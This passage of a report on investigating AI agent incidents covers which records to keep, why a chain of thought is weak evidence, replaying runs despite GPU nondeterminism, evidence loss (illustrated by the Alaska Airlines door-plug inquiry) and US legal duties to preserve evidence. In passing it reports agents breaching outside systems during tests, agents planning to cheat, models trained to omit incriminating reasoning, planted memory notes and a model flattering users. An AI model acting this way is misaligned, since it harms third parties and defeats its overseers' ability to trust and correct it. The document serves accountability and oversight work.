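| Tool and network logs | Which commands ran, and which outside systems did the agent reach? | The company running the agent, tool providers and cloud companies |
| Scorers and training environments | What behaviour did the test or the training reward? | The developer, or a contractor |
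| Monitoring alerts | When could the company have known? | The company running the agent |
| Staff messages, approvals and interviews | What did people know, and what did they decide? | The company and the individuals |
| Logs of victims and other third parties | What did the agent do to outside systems? | The victims and their suppliers |

One company often holds most of these records. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the deployer, the organisation that runs an agent and offers it to users, can in principle see all inputs and outputs. It may choose not to store the inputs, to respect users' privacy. A tool provider sees only the requests made to its own service. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, there may be no company with a transcript.

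An agent may have filters on its inputs or a second model that checks the first one's answers. A complete transcript therefore includes the conversation and the inputs and outputs of every component, which Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping. Without these records, an investigator may see that a harmful command went through but not know whether a filter failed to catch it or never received it.

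The version history matters because a product can keep its name while its model changes. GPT-4o, for example, kept its name after an update that caused it to flatter users. Developers should therefore keep a change log for each version, covering new training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding.

Tool records also have gaps. A log may show that an agent pressed "buy" but not what was in the shopping cart. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. The user may be the only person who knows which accounts and permissions the agent had.

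When an incident happens during a test, the scorer and the test environment may be as important as the transcript. In the Hugging Face case, transcripts could show agents failing repeatedly, but someone had to examine the target programs to establish that success was sometimes impossible.

Monitoring alerts help show whether a company knew about a problem and failed to act, or did not know about it. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring: fast filters that screen inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. The absence of an alert proves little, since in an analysis they cite of incidents in generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the cases. That figure covers production incidents in general, so it is only a rough guide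 to how often monitors would miss a misbehaving agent.

Technical logs do not show why a manager approved a risky test. For that, an investigator needs what Sidhu and colleagues call organisational context, which includes documented safeguards, registers of the risks the company had assumed, and how staff could approve or escalate a decision. Interviews can fill in the rest. But people's memories change once they know the outcome, so a message an engineer sent the day before the incident is usually better evidence of what she believed at the time than a later interview.

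The victim's logs are valuable because the company under investigation did not produce them. An investigator can use them to confirm the developer's account or find a gap in it. But they usually record low-level events, such as a request arriving at a server, without showing what the agent was trying to do or even that an agent was involved. Chan and colleagues propose that agents attach an identifier to their requests, which would let an investigator match an entry in the victim's log to a particular agent. An agent that is breaking rules may not carry one. Clocks on separate systems can also be out of sync, which makes it harder to put events from two sets of logs in order.

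### What reporting schemes still miss

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain, and adds several things to the 2025 framework.

One record of an AI failure is the log of everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory. Some agents keep notes between runs, so an attacker could plant a false note weeks before it does any harm. The transcript of the final run would show the agent reading the note but not how the note got into memory.

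Investigators also need a record of the chain of delegation. A person may give a task to an agent, which passes part of it to a second agent. The second agent may act with the person's permissions or with its own. Without a record of each step, an investigator may not be able to tell whether someone asked for the harmful action or an agent further down the chain introduced it.

Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy an agent actually had. A design document may require human approval for every change, but only a record of the incident can show whether anyone gave it. They want a log of all messages between agents as well, because harm can come from how components interact even if each one works as intended.

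The European Union's AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime, but it does not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could apparently comply and still lack the log entry investigators need to explain a failure.

This list is expert opinion, compiled without a test of whether investigators who had all these records would find the right cause more often. Fuller logs take up more storage and contain more personal data. Nobody has settled how much of the activity before and after an incident a company should log.

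The forms companies use to report incidents also differ. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft template focuses on details that identify the product, such as its serial number and software version, while a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. They attribute the variation to a lack of agreement on what a report is for. A form meant to establish the cause of an incident has to be longer than one that only flags a case for investigation. Even simple fields can be ambiguous. The Commission's template includes an incident's end date but doesn't define it, so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

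### Why a chain of thought is weak evidence of reasons

An investigator who has every record in the table can establish what the agent did, often minute by minute, but not necessarily why. The transcript does not record the calculations the model carried out with its weights between receiving its input and producing its output.

The chain of thought may not fill this gap, even though it often reads like an explanation, because it is itself an output of the model. Ezell and colleagues warn, citing research from 2023, that the reasoning a model writes down is not always faithful to the process that produces its answer. For instance, an agent might write that it chose a supplier on price when the order of the list had influenced the choice. Nothing in the text would reveal this, so the investigator would have to shuffle the list and see whether the choice changed.

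A chain of thought is still useful evidence. If an agent writes out a plan to cheat and then follows it step by step, the plan is good evidence that the cheating was deliberate. A missing plan is much weaker evidence of innocence, since training can teach a model to leave it out. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how much weight to give an innocent-looking chain of thought. Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to save the reasoning in full, partly because some attacks target the reasoning process itself.

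The safest use of a chain of thought is as a source of hypotheses. If it suggests that a particular sentence in the prompt triggered the failure, an investigator can remove the sentence and run the agent again to see whether the failure recurs. This requires the ability to replay the incident.

### Replaying a run

An exact replay is an attempt to make the same model produce the same text and actions again. It involves five steps:

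1. Restore the agent, with the same version of the weights, the scaffolding and the tools.
2. Restore the complete input and settings, including the system prompt, the contents of the agent's memory and any random seed (the number that determines a computer's supposedly random choices).
3. Replace the outside world with a recording. Websites change, and nobody should repeat an attack on a live server, so the investigator feeds the agent the responses that its tools returned the first time.
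4. Match the hardware and the software that runs it, including the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs).
5. Run the agent and compare its output with the transcript until they differ. After that point the recorded responses may no longer fit what the agent asks for.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, inserted the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received slightly different inputs. This alone caused up to 37.6 percent of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs, when otherwise none would have. They had to hold the date constant to avoid mistaking the effect for a hardware fault.

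Even a perfect copy of the input may not be enough to reproduce an AI's output. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always give the same output.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, the answer is 0.1. A model does a huge number of additions, and changing their order can slightly alter the final probabilities. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied. Then the model may choose the other token, and everything it writes afterwards is based on a different text.

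Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same batch would give the same result every time, but a user can't control how many others are sending requests. An agent's exact wording may therefore depend partly on other users' requests, which an ordinary transcript does not record.

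Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. The researchers then replaced the relevant calculations with versions whose order of additions did not depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

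That was a harmless question with answers of 1,000 tokens. An agent's transcript can run to millions, with many more near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size, and found that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output can grow into different chains of thought. According to Cooper and colleagues, the reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9 percent. The same prompt can therefore lead to different stated reasons on different machines, which is another reason for caution about any single chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that driver versions and library updates can also change the arithmetic, so routine maintenance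 after an incident may prevent an exact replay.

Developers can make their systems easier to replay, but doing so can slow them down. In a speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's method took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26, and it does not guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues built a version of the model's main calculations that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. They ran each test on a single GPU with fairly small models and left some other parts of the calculation unchanged, so it is not yet clear how well this would work for a frontier model spread over many machines. Either method has to be in place before the incident, because installing it afterwards would make the replays match each other but not necessarily the original run.

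Investigators can answer many questions without an exact replay. With the model's weights, they can feed the recorded transcript back through the model and calculate how probable each token was when it appeared. The model does not generate the text again, so rounding differences cannot make it diverge from the transcript. The calculation would show, for example, whether a harmful command was nearly certain or unlikely at that moment. This requires much deeper access than a normal customer has, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers provide it on site or through a special interface when an incident is severe enough.

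### Reproducing rare behaviour

The other approach is to run the agent many times under similar conditions and count how often it misbehaves. This is expensive when the behaviour is rare, and rare behaviour still matters because companies run agents in large numbers. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, a tester who runs it 100 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If 700 agents run once each, the chance that at least one does it is about 50 percent.

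Let *p* be the probability that the behaviour occurs in one run. The probability that it does not occur is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it fails to occur in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An investigator who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once has to bring that figure down to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For *p* = 1/1,000 the formula gives 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 runs.

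| Frequency of the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each run, investigators need about three divided by *p* runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. By the same rule, if 300 runs produce no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. A company that announces a fix after 300 clean runs has therefore given very little evidence that it fixed a fault that appeared once in 1,000 runs.

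The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that *p* stays the same. At temperature zero, the runs may not be independent. On an otherwise idle server with a fixed batch size, 2,995 runs may be one run repeated 2,995 times. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 answers were "New York City". At that rate, an investigator would need 373 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, but on an idle server she might never see it. She should use the original temperature, and if that was zero, she also has to vary the server load.

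Rerunning the agent from the start can be prohibitively expensive. If each run takes a million tokens, 2,995 runs take about three billion. With a full transcript, the investigator can instead restart the agent from a point shortly before it misbehaved. If one in ten of the restarted runs goes wrong, 29 will probably be enough to reproduce the behaviour. The investigator then knows how likely the behaviour was once the agent had reached that point, but not how often agents get there.

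Reproducing a failure from the beginning is harder when it depends on several agents. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared information, so their runs were not independent trials. To repeat such a failure, an investigator would have to rerun the whole group each time. With 700 agents, 2,995 repetitions would mean about 2.1 million individual runs.

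## How evidence is lost through routine and accident

An investigator can replay or rerun an agent only if the records still exist, and many disappear within weeks even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Computers overwrite old logs to make room for new ones, and companies delete personal data because they promised users they would. Sometimes nobody recorded the crucial fact at all. These gaps can look like deliberate deletion, so an investigator has to establish how they arose before drawing conclusions from them.

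In one well-documented aviation inquiry, investigators lacked a sound recording, security video and a repair record, and witness accounts could not replace them.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel blew out of its left side at about 14,800 feet. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening some airlines use as an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely with all 177 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the four bolts meant to keep the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

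The cause went back to September 2023, when workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that a supplier could replace five faulty rivets beside it. To open it, they had to take out the bolts. Boeing's procedures required a removal record listing the steps for putting everything back and the inspections needed afterward, but nobody made one. Someone later closed the plug without its bolts, no inspector checked it, and other workers covered the area with insulation and wall panels.

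UPI (2024) reported that in March 2024 Boeing was still telling investigators it could not find records of the work. The final report concludes that nobody ever created the removal record. The difference matters because a lost record might still turn up, while the failure to create one is evidence about how the factory worked. A search of Boeing's system supports the report's conclusion. It found 62 other occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed a door plug on other aircraft, all with removal records, so the system evidently kept such records when somebody made them.

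Security cameras might have shown who did the work, but Boeing kept its video for only 30 days. The plug was closed by the evening of 19 September, so on that schedule the last useful footage disappeared around 19 October, eleven weeks before the accident in January.

The witnesses did not supply the missing information. Badge records placed the door team's manager and four of its members at the aircraft on the morning the plug was opened, but none of them said they knew who had opened it. An entry made in the factory's work tracker at 7:00 that morning records the manager saying that a mechanic was opening the door. He later stated that he had no independent memory of asking for this. The only team member with real experience of door plugs was on leave.

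Investigators learned more from physical marks and a photograph. The bolt holes had none of the damage that would have occurred if the plug had torn away with the bolts in place. Employees had also texted each other about refitting the cabin, and a picture one of them sent at about 18:39 on 19 September happened to include the closed plug. Bolts were missing from all three bolt positions visible in the picture. The NTSB could therefore establish what had gone wrong and roughly when, but not who was responsible. As a result, it could not determine whether those people had been trained well enough to know that they needed a removal record.

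Investigators also lost the sound from the cockpit. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio and ran for as long as the aircraft had power. Alaska Airlines' manual told pilots to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but they did not. By the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft to pull it, the oldest surviving audio dated from 18:31, about 80 minutes after the blowout and more than an hour after landing. The captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk to each other over the interphone, and without the recording the NTSB could not tell whether anything besides the noise was to blame. The answer would have helped it decide whether to recommend changes to the equipment, procedures or training. The flight data recorder, which must hold at least 25 hours of instrument readings, still had the whole flight.

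This kind of evidence is especially likely to be lost after a near miss. A severe crash often cuts the power to the recorder, but after a near miss the aircraft lands normally and the recorder keeps running, recording over the event. The NTSB lists 22 investigations, from June 2019 to February 2025, that were hindered by overwritten cockpit audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. After one in Austin, Texas, in February 2023, both aircraft continued to operate and both recordings were lost.

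The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, and Congress required them in May 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added the requirement for new aircraft to its regulations in February 2026, in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). It applies to commercial aircraft that can carry 30 or more passengers and were built on or after 16 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). An FAA notice (2026) adds certain other aircraft built from 2 February 2027. Airlines have until May 2030 to refit older aircraft, including the one in the Portland accident. Until then, an airliner can still lose its cockpit audio in the same way.

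Longer recordings help only if someone remembers to save them. After the flight 1282 accident, Alaska Airlines made its dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as its pilots, responsible for saving recordings. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA retain audit records more than five years old and let its inspectors use them. Boeing's removal procedure had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years, and an inspector with five years of audits would have seen only half of that history.

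### How the same losses happen to AI systems

Text that an agent read but nobody stored is the closest equivalent to the missing removal record. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the input that misled an agent may exist only briefly, before or during the run. If a log contains only a web page's address, an investigator who visits the page a week later may find something harmless. They therefore recommend storing the agent's full context (everything available to the model as input) in a form that nobody can alter without being detected. This may not be possible for every product, because a company running an AI system can't always monitor the context its users supply, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

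Agents can also overwrite evidence during ordinary work. An agent that keeps notes may replace an old note with a new one, leaving no record of what its notes contained on the day of the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it sufficient to record the version number of a fixed data source, such as a published manual, but they want a full copy of any source the agent can write to.

Developers commonly test AI agents in containers, computing environments that software creates for each run and deletes afterward. Deleting them is good practice because leftover files could affect the next test, but it also destroys whatever the agent downloaded or wrote. The transcript may show that the agent created and ran a program, but not what the program contained.

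Scheduled deletion takes longer to destroy evidence, but an incident can take even longer to notice. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period could run out before anyone recognises an attack carried out in small steps, such as a series of false notes planted in an agent's memory.

An unannounced model update leaves the old transcripts intact but removes the system that produced them. If the developer replaces a model the day after it gave dangerous advice, an investigator who repeats the question may get a safe answer without realising that she is testing a different model. She could learn of the update from a change log, but she would still need the old weights to test the original.

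Retiring a model can prevent investigators from replaying a failure even if the developer keeps the weights, because the other software needed for the replay may stop working as engineers update the systems around it. Outside researchers are worse off because they usually lose access on the day the developer withdraws the model from sale.

Companies also delete transcripts for privacy, often because a user asks them to. Such a deletion may be proper but can still remove the only record of how an agent harmed someone else.

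Finally, people forget, and what they do remember can change. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with seven of the 50 in the "hit" group.

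An engineer who has read her employer's public account of an incident, or the agent's own chain of thought, could be influenced in much the same way. Investigators should therefore interview people early, before showing them the transcripts. They should also be wary of plausible stories that people come to treat as fact through repetition. Boeing's head of quality told reporters in June 2024 that the company knew its "move crew", which prepares aircraft to leave the factory, had closed the door plug. When the NTSB took her through the timeline, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

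### Stopping an agent without destroying the evidence

The evidence at Portland was lost because the aircraft stayed switched on, but with an AI agent, a shutdown may destroy the evidence. It can erase the programs in memory, temporary files and open connections to other computers. But if the agent is attacking someone's servers, a company can't leave it running while staff collect evidence.

The standard way to decide what to collect first in digital forensics is the order of volatility, which means starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Its best-known statement is *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), which Dominique Brezinski and Tom Killalea wrote in 2002. The table gives their order, with a suggested equivalent for an AI agent.

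| Order in RFC 3227 | Equivalent for an AI agent | Usual cause of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Processor registers and cache | The model's intermediate calculations on the GPUs | The end of the run |
| 2. Memory, running processes and network tables | Running programs, open connections, messages not yet delivered to other agents | Shutdown |
| 3. Temporary files | Files in the agent's container | Reset of the container |
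| 4. Disk | Transcripts and the agent's saved notes | Overwriting or scheduled deletion |
| 5. Remote logs and monitoring data | Logs held by tool providers, cloud companies and victims | Those organisations' own deletion schedules |
| 6. Physical configuration and network layout | Permissions, scaffolding, model version and hardware settings | Updates and maintenance |
| 7. Archived media | Saved weights, source code and backups | Loss of the software needed to use them |

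The order needs some adjustment for AI. The intermediate calculations disappear first, but an investigator who has the weights and a complete transcript can recompute them closely enough for most purposes. Files in the container are often irreplaceable, so she should normally save those first if there isn't time for both. Logs at another company may also need to move up the list. If a tool provider deletes its logs after seven days, someone needs to ask for them at once, even though the developer's own disks are easier to reach.

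Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a system down before collecting the evidence. They also warn that disconnecting it from the network can set off a program designed to wipe evidence when the connection drops. Their advice is better suited to an intrusion that has already done its damage than to one still in progress.

A company can often contain an agent without immediately shutting it down. It can cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, block its outgoing traffic and freeze the container, which pauses the programs but leaves their memory in place. Staff can then copy the memory and temporary files before shutting anything down. They also have to turn off automatic clean-up, or the software may delete the container as soon as the agent stops.

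Freezing does not affect programs that the agent has already started on someone else's computers, and connections to outside services will soon time out. The tool also has to be ready in advance, since engineers are unlikely to build a reliable way to freeze hundreds of containers during an attack. A company without such a tool should shut down an agent that is doing serious harm and accept the loss of evidence. It should then record what it switched off and when, so that an investigator can at least tell the effects of the shutdown from those of the incident.

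### How long a log has to last

A simple model shows how the length of time a company keeps its logs affects what an investigator will find. Suppose an incident lasts *T* days, someone discovers it *D* days after it ends, and the company keeps each day's logs for *W* days. On the day of discovery the logs go back *W* days, but the most recent *D* of those came after the incident. That leaves *W* − *D* days of the incident itself, so the surviving share is

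(*W* − *D*) / *T*

A negative result means nothing survives, and a result above 1 means everything does. To keep a complete record, *W* must be at least *D* + *T*.

If an incident lasts six days and is discovered six days after it ends, a log that keeps entries for 7 days will hold only the last day of the incident, or one sixth of the record. A log that keeps entries for 30 days will still hold the whole record.

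The formula assumes that the company stops deleting logs as soon as the failure is discovered. In practice, someone must first realise that the logs matter, find out who controls them and turn off scheduled deletion. Each day this takes adds a day to *D*.

| Logs kept for | Share surviving if deletion stops at once | Share surviving if it stops a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | One sixth | None |
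| 10 days | Two thirds | Half |
| 12 days | All | Five sixths |
| 30 days | All | All |

When logs are deleted after seven days, waiting even one day to act can destroy all the evidence that remains. A company therefore needs to know in advance who can suspend deletion, including at weekends.

The surviving part of the record is also always the end of the incident. An investigator with one sixth of a six-day record has only the last day, when the agents may have been doing the most damage, and not the earlier days, when they found the weakness or began to work together. That sixth may contain much less than a sixth of the evidence about the cause.

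*W* also differs between records. At Boeing, the work on the door plug took about two days and the accident came 108 days later, so video kept for 30 days could not have survived until then, but the texted photograph did. An investigator should therefore work out what period the surviving records cover for each source separately. If she has 30 days of network logs but only seven days of transcripts, she may see that an agent contacted an outside server but not why.

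Anthropic's 2026 review of its own transcripts shows how large *D* can be for an AI incident. The review began in July and found incidents going back to April in which the company's models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations on 30 July. The delay for an April incident was therefore between 62 days (30 April to 1 July) and 120 days (1 April to 30 July).

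If Anthropic had kept its logs for 30 days, it would have had no transcripts from April by the time it started looking. With 90 days, it might have caught an incident from late April but would have lost one from 1 April before the review began. With 180 days, it would have had all the April transcripts. A company that deleted its transcripts after a month could have carried out an equally careful review and honestly reported finding nothing from April, and its record would have looked better than Anthropic's because it had kept less evidence.

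The earliest incident a review finds may be only the earliest for which transcripts survive, rather than the first that occurred. Any company that publishes such a review should give the date of the oldest transcript it searched and say whether it had all the later ones. Otherwise, when the review reports no incidents for a period, readers can't tell whether none occurred or the transcripts were missing.

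### The objections to keeping everything

Keeping every transcript indefinitely would be the simplest way to preserve more evidence, but the main objection is privacy. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an agent with access to someone's email will also copy messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Under the data minimisation principle in European data-protection law, organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. Keeping every conversation in case of an investigation is hard to reconcile with this principle, because very few will ever matter to one.

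Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced the names or combined the data. They accept that minimising data conflicts with preserving evidence, since a company that keeps less data may not have logs detailed enough to trace an incident. An archive is also a security risk because it may contain passwords, unpublished weaknesses in other companies' software and detailed examples of successful attacks. It becomes a more attractive target as it grows.

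To protect users' privacy, a company could encrypt old transcripts and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could read them alone. Cockpit recorders are a partial precedent. They must now keep far more of pilots' conversation than before, and the NTSB is still forbidden to release the audio. Splitting the key protects users from curious employees and from a thief who gets only half of it, but it doesn't satisfy someone who objects to the company keeping the data at all.

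Pustozerova and colleagues make a related distinction between the evidence a company logs and the information it later discloses. They note that an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor to force its secrets into a public report. A company can reduce that danger by limiting what the report contains, without deleting the logs.

Another reply is to keep most transcripts briefly and hold some longer after a trigger, such as a monitoring alert, a user's complaint or a message from a victim. This greatly reduces the personal data in storage. But it fails when no trigger occurs in time. In a case like Anthropic's, where a review finds incidents months later, the company might already have deleted the transcripts.

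A random sample would partly cover that weakness. It can reveal a recurring fault, though it will probably miss the record of a single disaster. Suppose a company keeps a random 5 percent of its transcripts for a year, whether or not anything seemed wrong. If an agent misbehaved in 60 separate runs, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If it misbehaved only once, the chance is 5 percent.

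Cost is a weaker objection to keeping text than to keeping other evidence. A token is roughly four characters of English, so a transcript of 10 million tokens takes up about 40 megabytes, and a thousand of them would fit on an ordinary laptop. Copies of an agent's working memory are much bigger. At 16 gigabytes each, a thousand would need 16 terabytes, and few companies would want to save them for every routine run. For a popular consumer product, even text takes up a lot of storage, and someone has to manage, protect and search it. Pustozerova and colleagues say nobody has yet studied in depth how to balance forensic value, storage and data protection.

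The privacy objection is also much weaker for internal tests than for customers' conversations. A test agent usually works on invented tasks in an artificial environment, so its transcript may contain little or no personal data unless the agent escapes and reaches real systems. Both the Hugging Face attack and the incidents Anthropic found began in tests. A developer could reasonably keep complete test transcripts for a year or more and delete customers' conversations after a month unless they are linked to an alert or a complaint.

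## Legal duties to keep evidence

A company that deletes old logs on schedule usually breaks no law unless it had a duty to keep them. Some of these duties begin with an event, such as a plane crash or a threatened lawsuit. Others apply from the start of an activity. An auditor, for example, has to keep her working papers even if nobody ever questions the audit. The difference matters for AI because an incident can go unnoticed for months, and if the duty begins only when someone notices, the company may already have deleted the evidence.

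The table sets out the main American duties that predate AI.

| Source of the duty | What starts it | What it covers | How long it lasts | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulations | An accident or incident that the operator must report | Wreckage, recordings, records of the aircraft and crew, documents about the accident | Until the NTSB takes custody or gives a release | Civil penalties, and prison for knowingly hiding parts of the aircraft |
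| Civil litigation | A lawsuit, or good reason to expect one | Relevant information under a party's control | Normally until the dispute is over | Remedies that make up for the loss, or defeat in the case if the loss was intentional |
| 18 USC 1519 | A federal matter, even one that has not yet begun | Any record that someone might destroy in order to obstruct it | No fixed period | Up to 20 years in prison |
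| 18 USC 1520 | An audit of a company that issues securities | The auditor's working papers | Five years | Up to 10 years in prison |
| AS 1215 | An audit under American public-company standards | The complete audit file | Seven years | Discipline by the audit regulator |

### After an aircraft accident

eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires an aircraft's operator to preserve evidence without waiting for the NTSB to ask. The duty covers flight and voice recordings, maintenance records and crew records. It also covers internal documents and memoranda "dealing with the accident or incident", so an airline can't discard its own review of a crash because the findings are unfavorable.

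Nobody may move the wreckage before the board takes custody, except to rescue people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. Anyone who has to move it should first sketch or photograph its original position where possible. The same rule would suit a company that has to shut down a dangerous AI agent.

The regulation sets no penalty, but Section 1155 of Title 49 provides for civil penalties, and for up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly and without authority removes or conceals part of an aircraft involved in an accident. A legal duty does not guarantee that the evidence survives. The operator has to preserve records only "to the extent possible". Alaska Airlines was already under this duty when flight 1282 landed, yet the plane's voice recorder kept running and recorded over the audio of the blowout.

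### When someone may sue

In American civil courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. The duty comes from the common law, meaning earlier judicial decisions. A company usually meets it by issuing a legal hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, governs what a federal court can do if a party loses electronic information it should have kept. The rule does not itself create a duty to preserve evidence, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains.

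A court can act under the rule only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it. The steps need not be perfect, although judges expect more from a company that has experience with litigation. The court's options then depend on why the information disappeared.

If a party lost the evidence through negligence, the court must normally find that the loss harmed the other side's case, and may do only what is needed to cure that harm. It could let the jury hear about the missing evidence, treat certain facts as established or bar the negligent party from raising a particular defence. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, the court can tell the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to that party (an adverse inference), or decide the whole case against it. The opponent does not have to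 show that the loss did any harm. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that several federal appeals courts had previously allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's servers and the hospital threatens to sue the developer. One of the developer's engineers forgets to switch off a 30-day deletion schedule, and the transcripts are deleted. The hospital's lawyers could probably tell the jury about this, but the judge could not instruct the jury to assume that the transcripts were damning. The judge could give that instruction if the engineer had left the schedule running in the hope that the transcripts would disappear. The two cases look identical from outside the company, because the same software deleted the same files on the same day. The hospital would need staff messages or testimony to tell them apart.

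A separate legal duty to keep the transcripts would make intent easier to prove. According to the *Judicature* article, a court may infer intent when a party knew of such a duty and usually complied with it, but disregarded it in the case before the court. A retention rule for AI developers would therefore be useful in court as well as in safety investigations.

The rule also treats electronic evidence more leniently than physical evidence. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), the plaintiff in a product-liability case destroyed the car, perhaps only through negligence, before the manufacturer could examine it. A federal appeals court held that this justified dismissing his claim. If the product had been an AI model and he had carelessly deleted the only copy of its weights, Rule 37(e) would probably have prevented the court from dismissing the case without proof of intent. The lenient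 standard will apply to most evidence of AI failures, because almost all of it is electronic.

Even a deliberate attempt to destroy evidence can fall outside the rule. If a developer deletes its logs but a cloud provider has a copy, the information is not lost, and the court needs another basis for punishing the developer. The rule also binds only the parties to a lawsuit. A party can be responsible for data that someone else stores for it, and courts have sanctioned a party that lost data because it stopped paying its storage provider. But an unrelated company whose tool the agent used has no duty under the rule to keep its logs.

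### When deletion becomes a crime

After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about its client Enron, Congress tightened the criminal law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*Document Destruction after Enron*, 2005). The Act added sections 1519 and 1520 to the federal criminal code.

Section 1519 of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (govinfo) makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct or influence a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The agency need not have opened an investigation, because the section also covers acts in "contemplation" of one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002) explains the gap in earlier law, where one offence required a pending proceeding and another applied to people who corruptly persuaded others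 to destroy evidence but not to someone who shredded it alone.

An engineer who edits a transcript because she expects the FTC to ask for it could therefore commit a crime under section 1519 before the FTC has written to anyone. But section 1519 forbids obstruction and does not create a general duty to keep records. It does not apply if the same transcript is deleted on schedule and nobody was thinking about an investigation. It also does not cover purely private lawsuits or inquiries that belong only to a state, although other laws may.

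Section 1520, by contrast, requires accountants who audit companies that issue securities to keep their working papers for five years. Knowingly and wilfully failing to do so is a crime, even if the accountant didn't intend to obstruct anyone. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that an investigation was expected, because the audit itself creates the duty.

### The audit file

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work be able to understand from the audit file what the audit team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work and who reviewed it.

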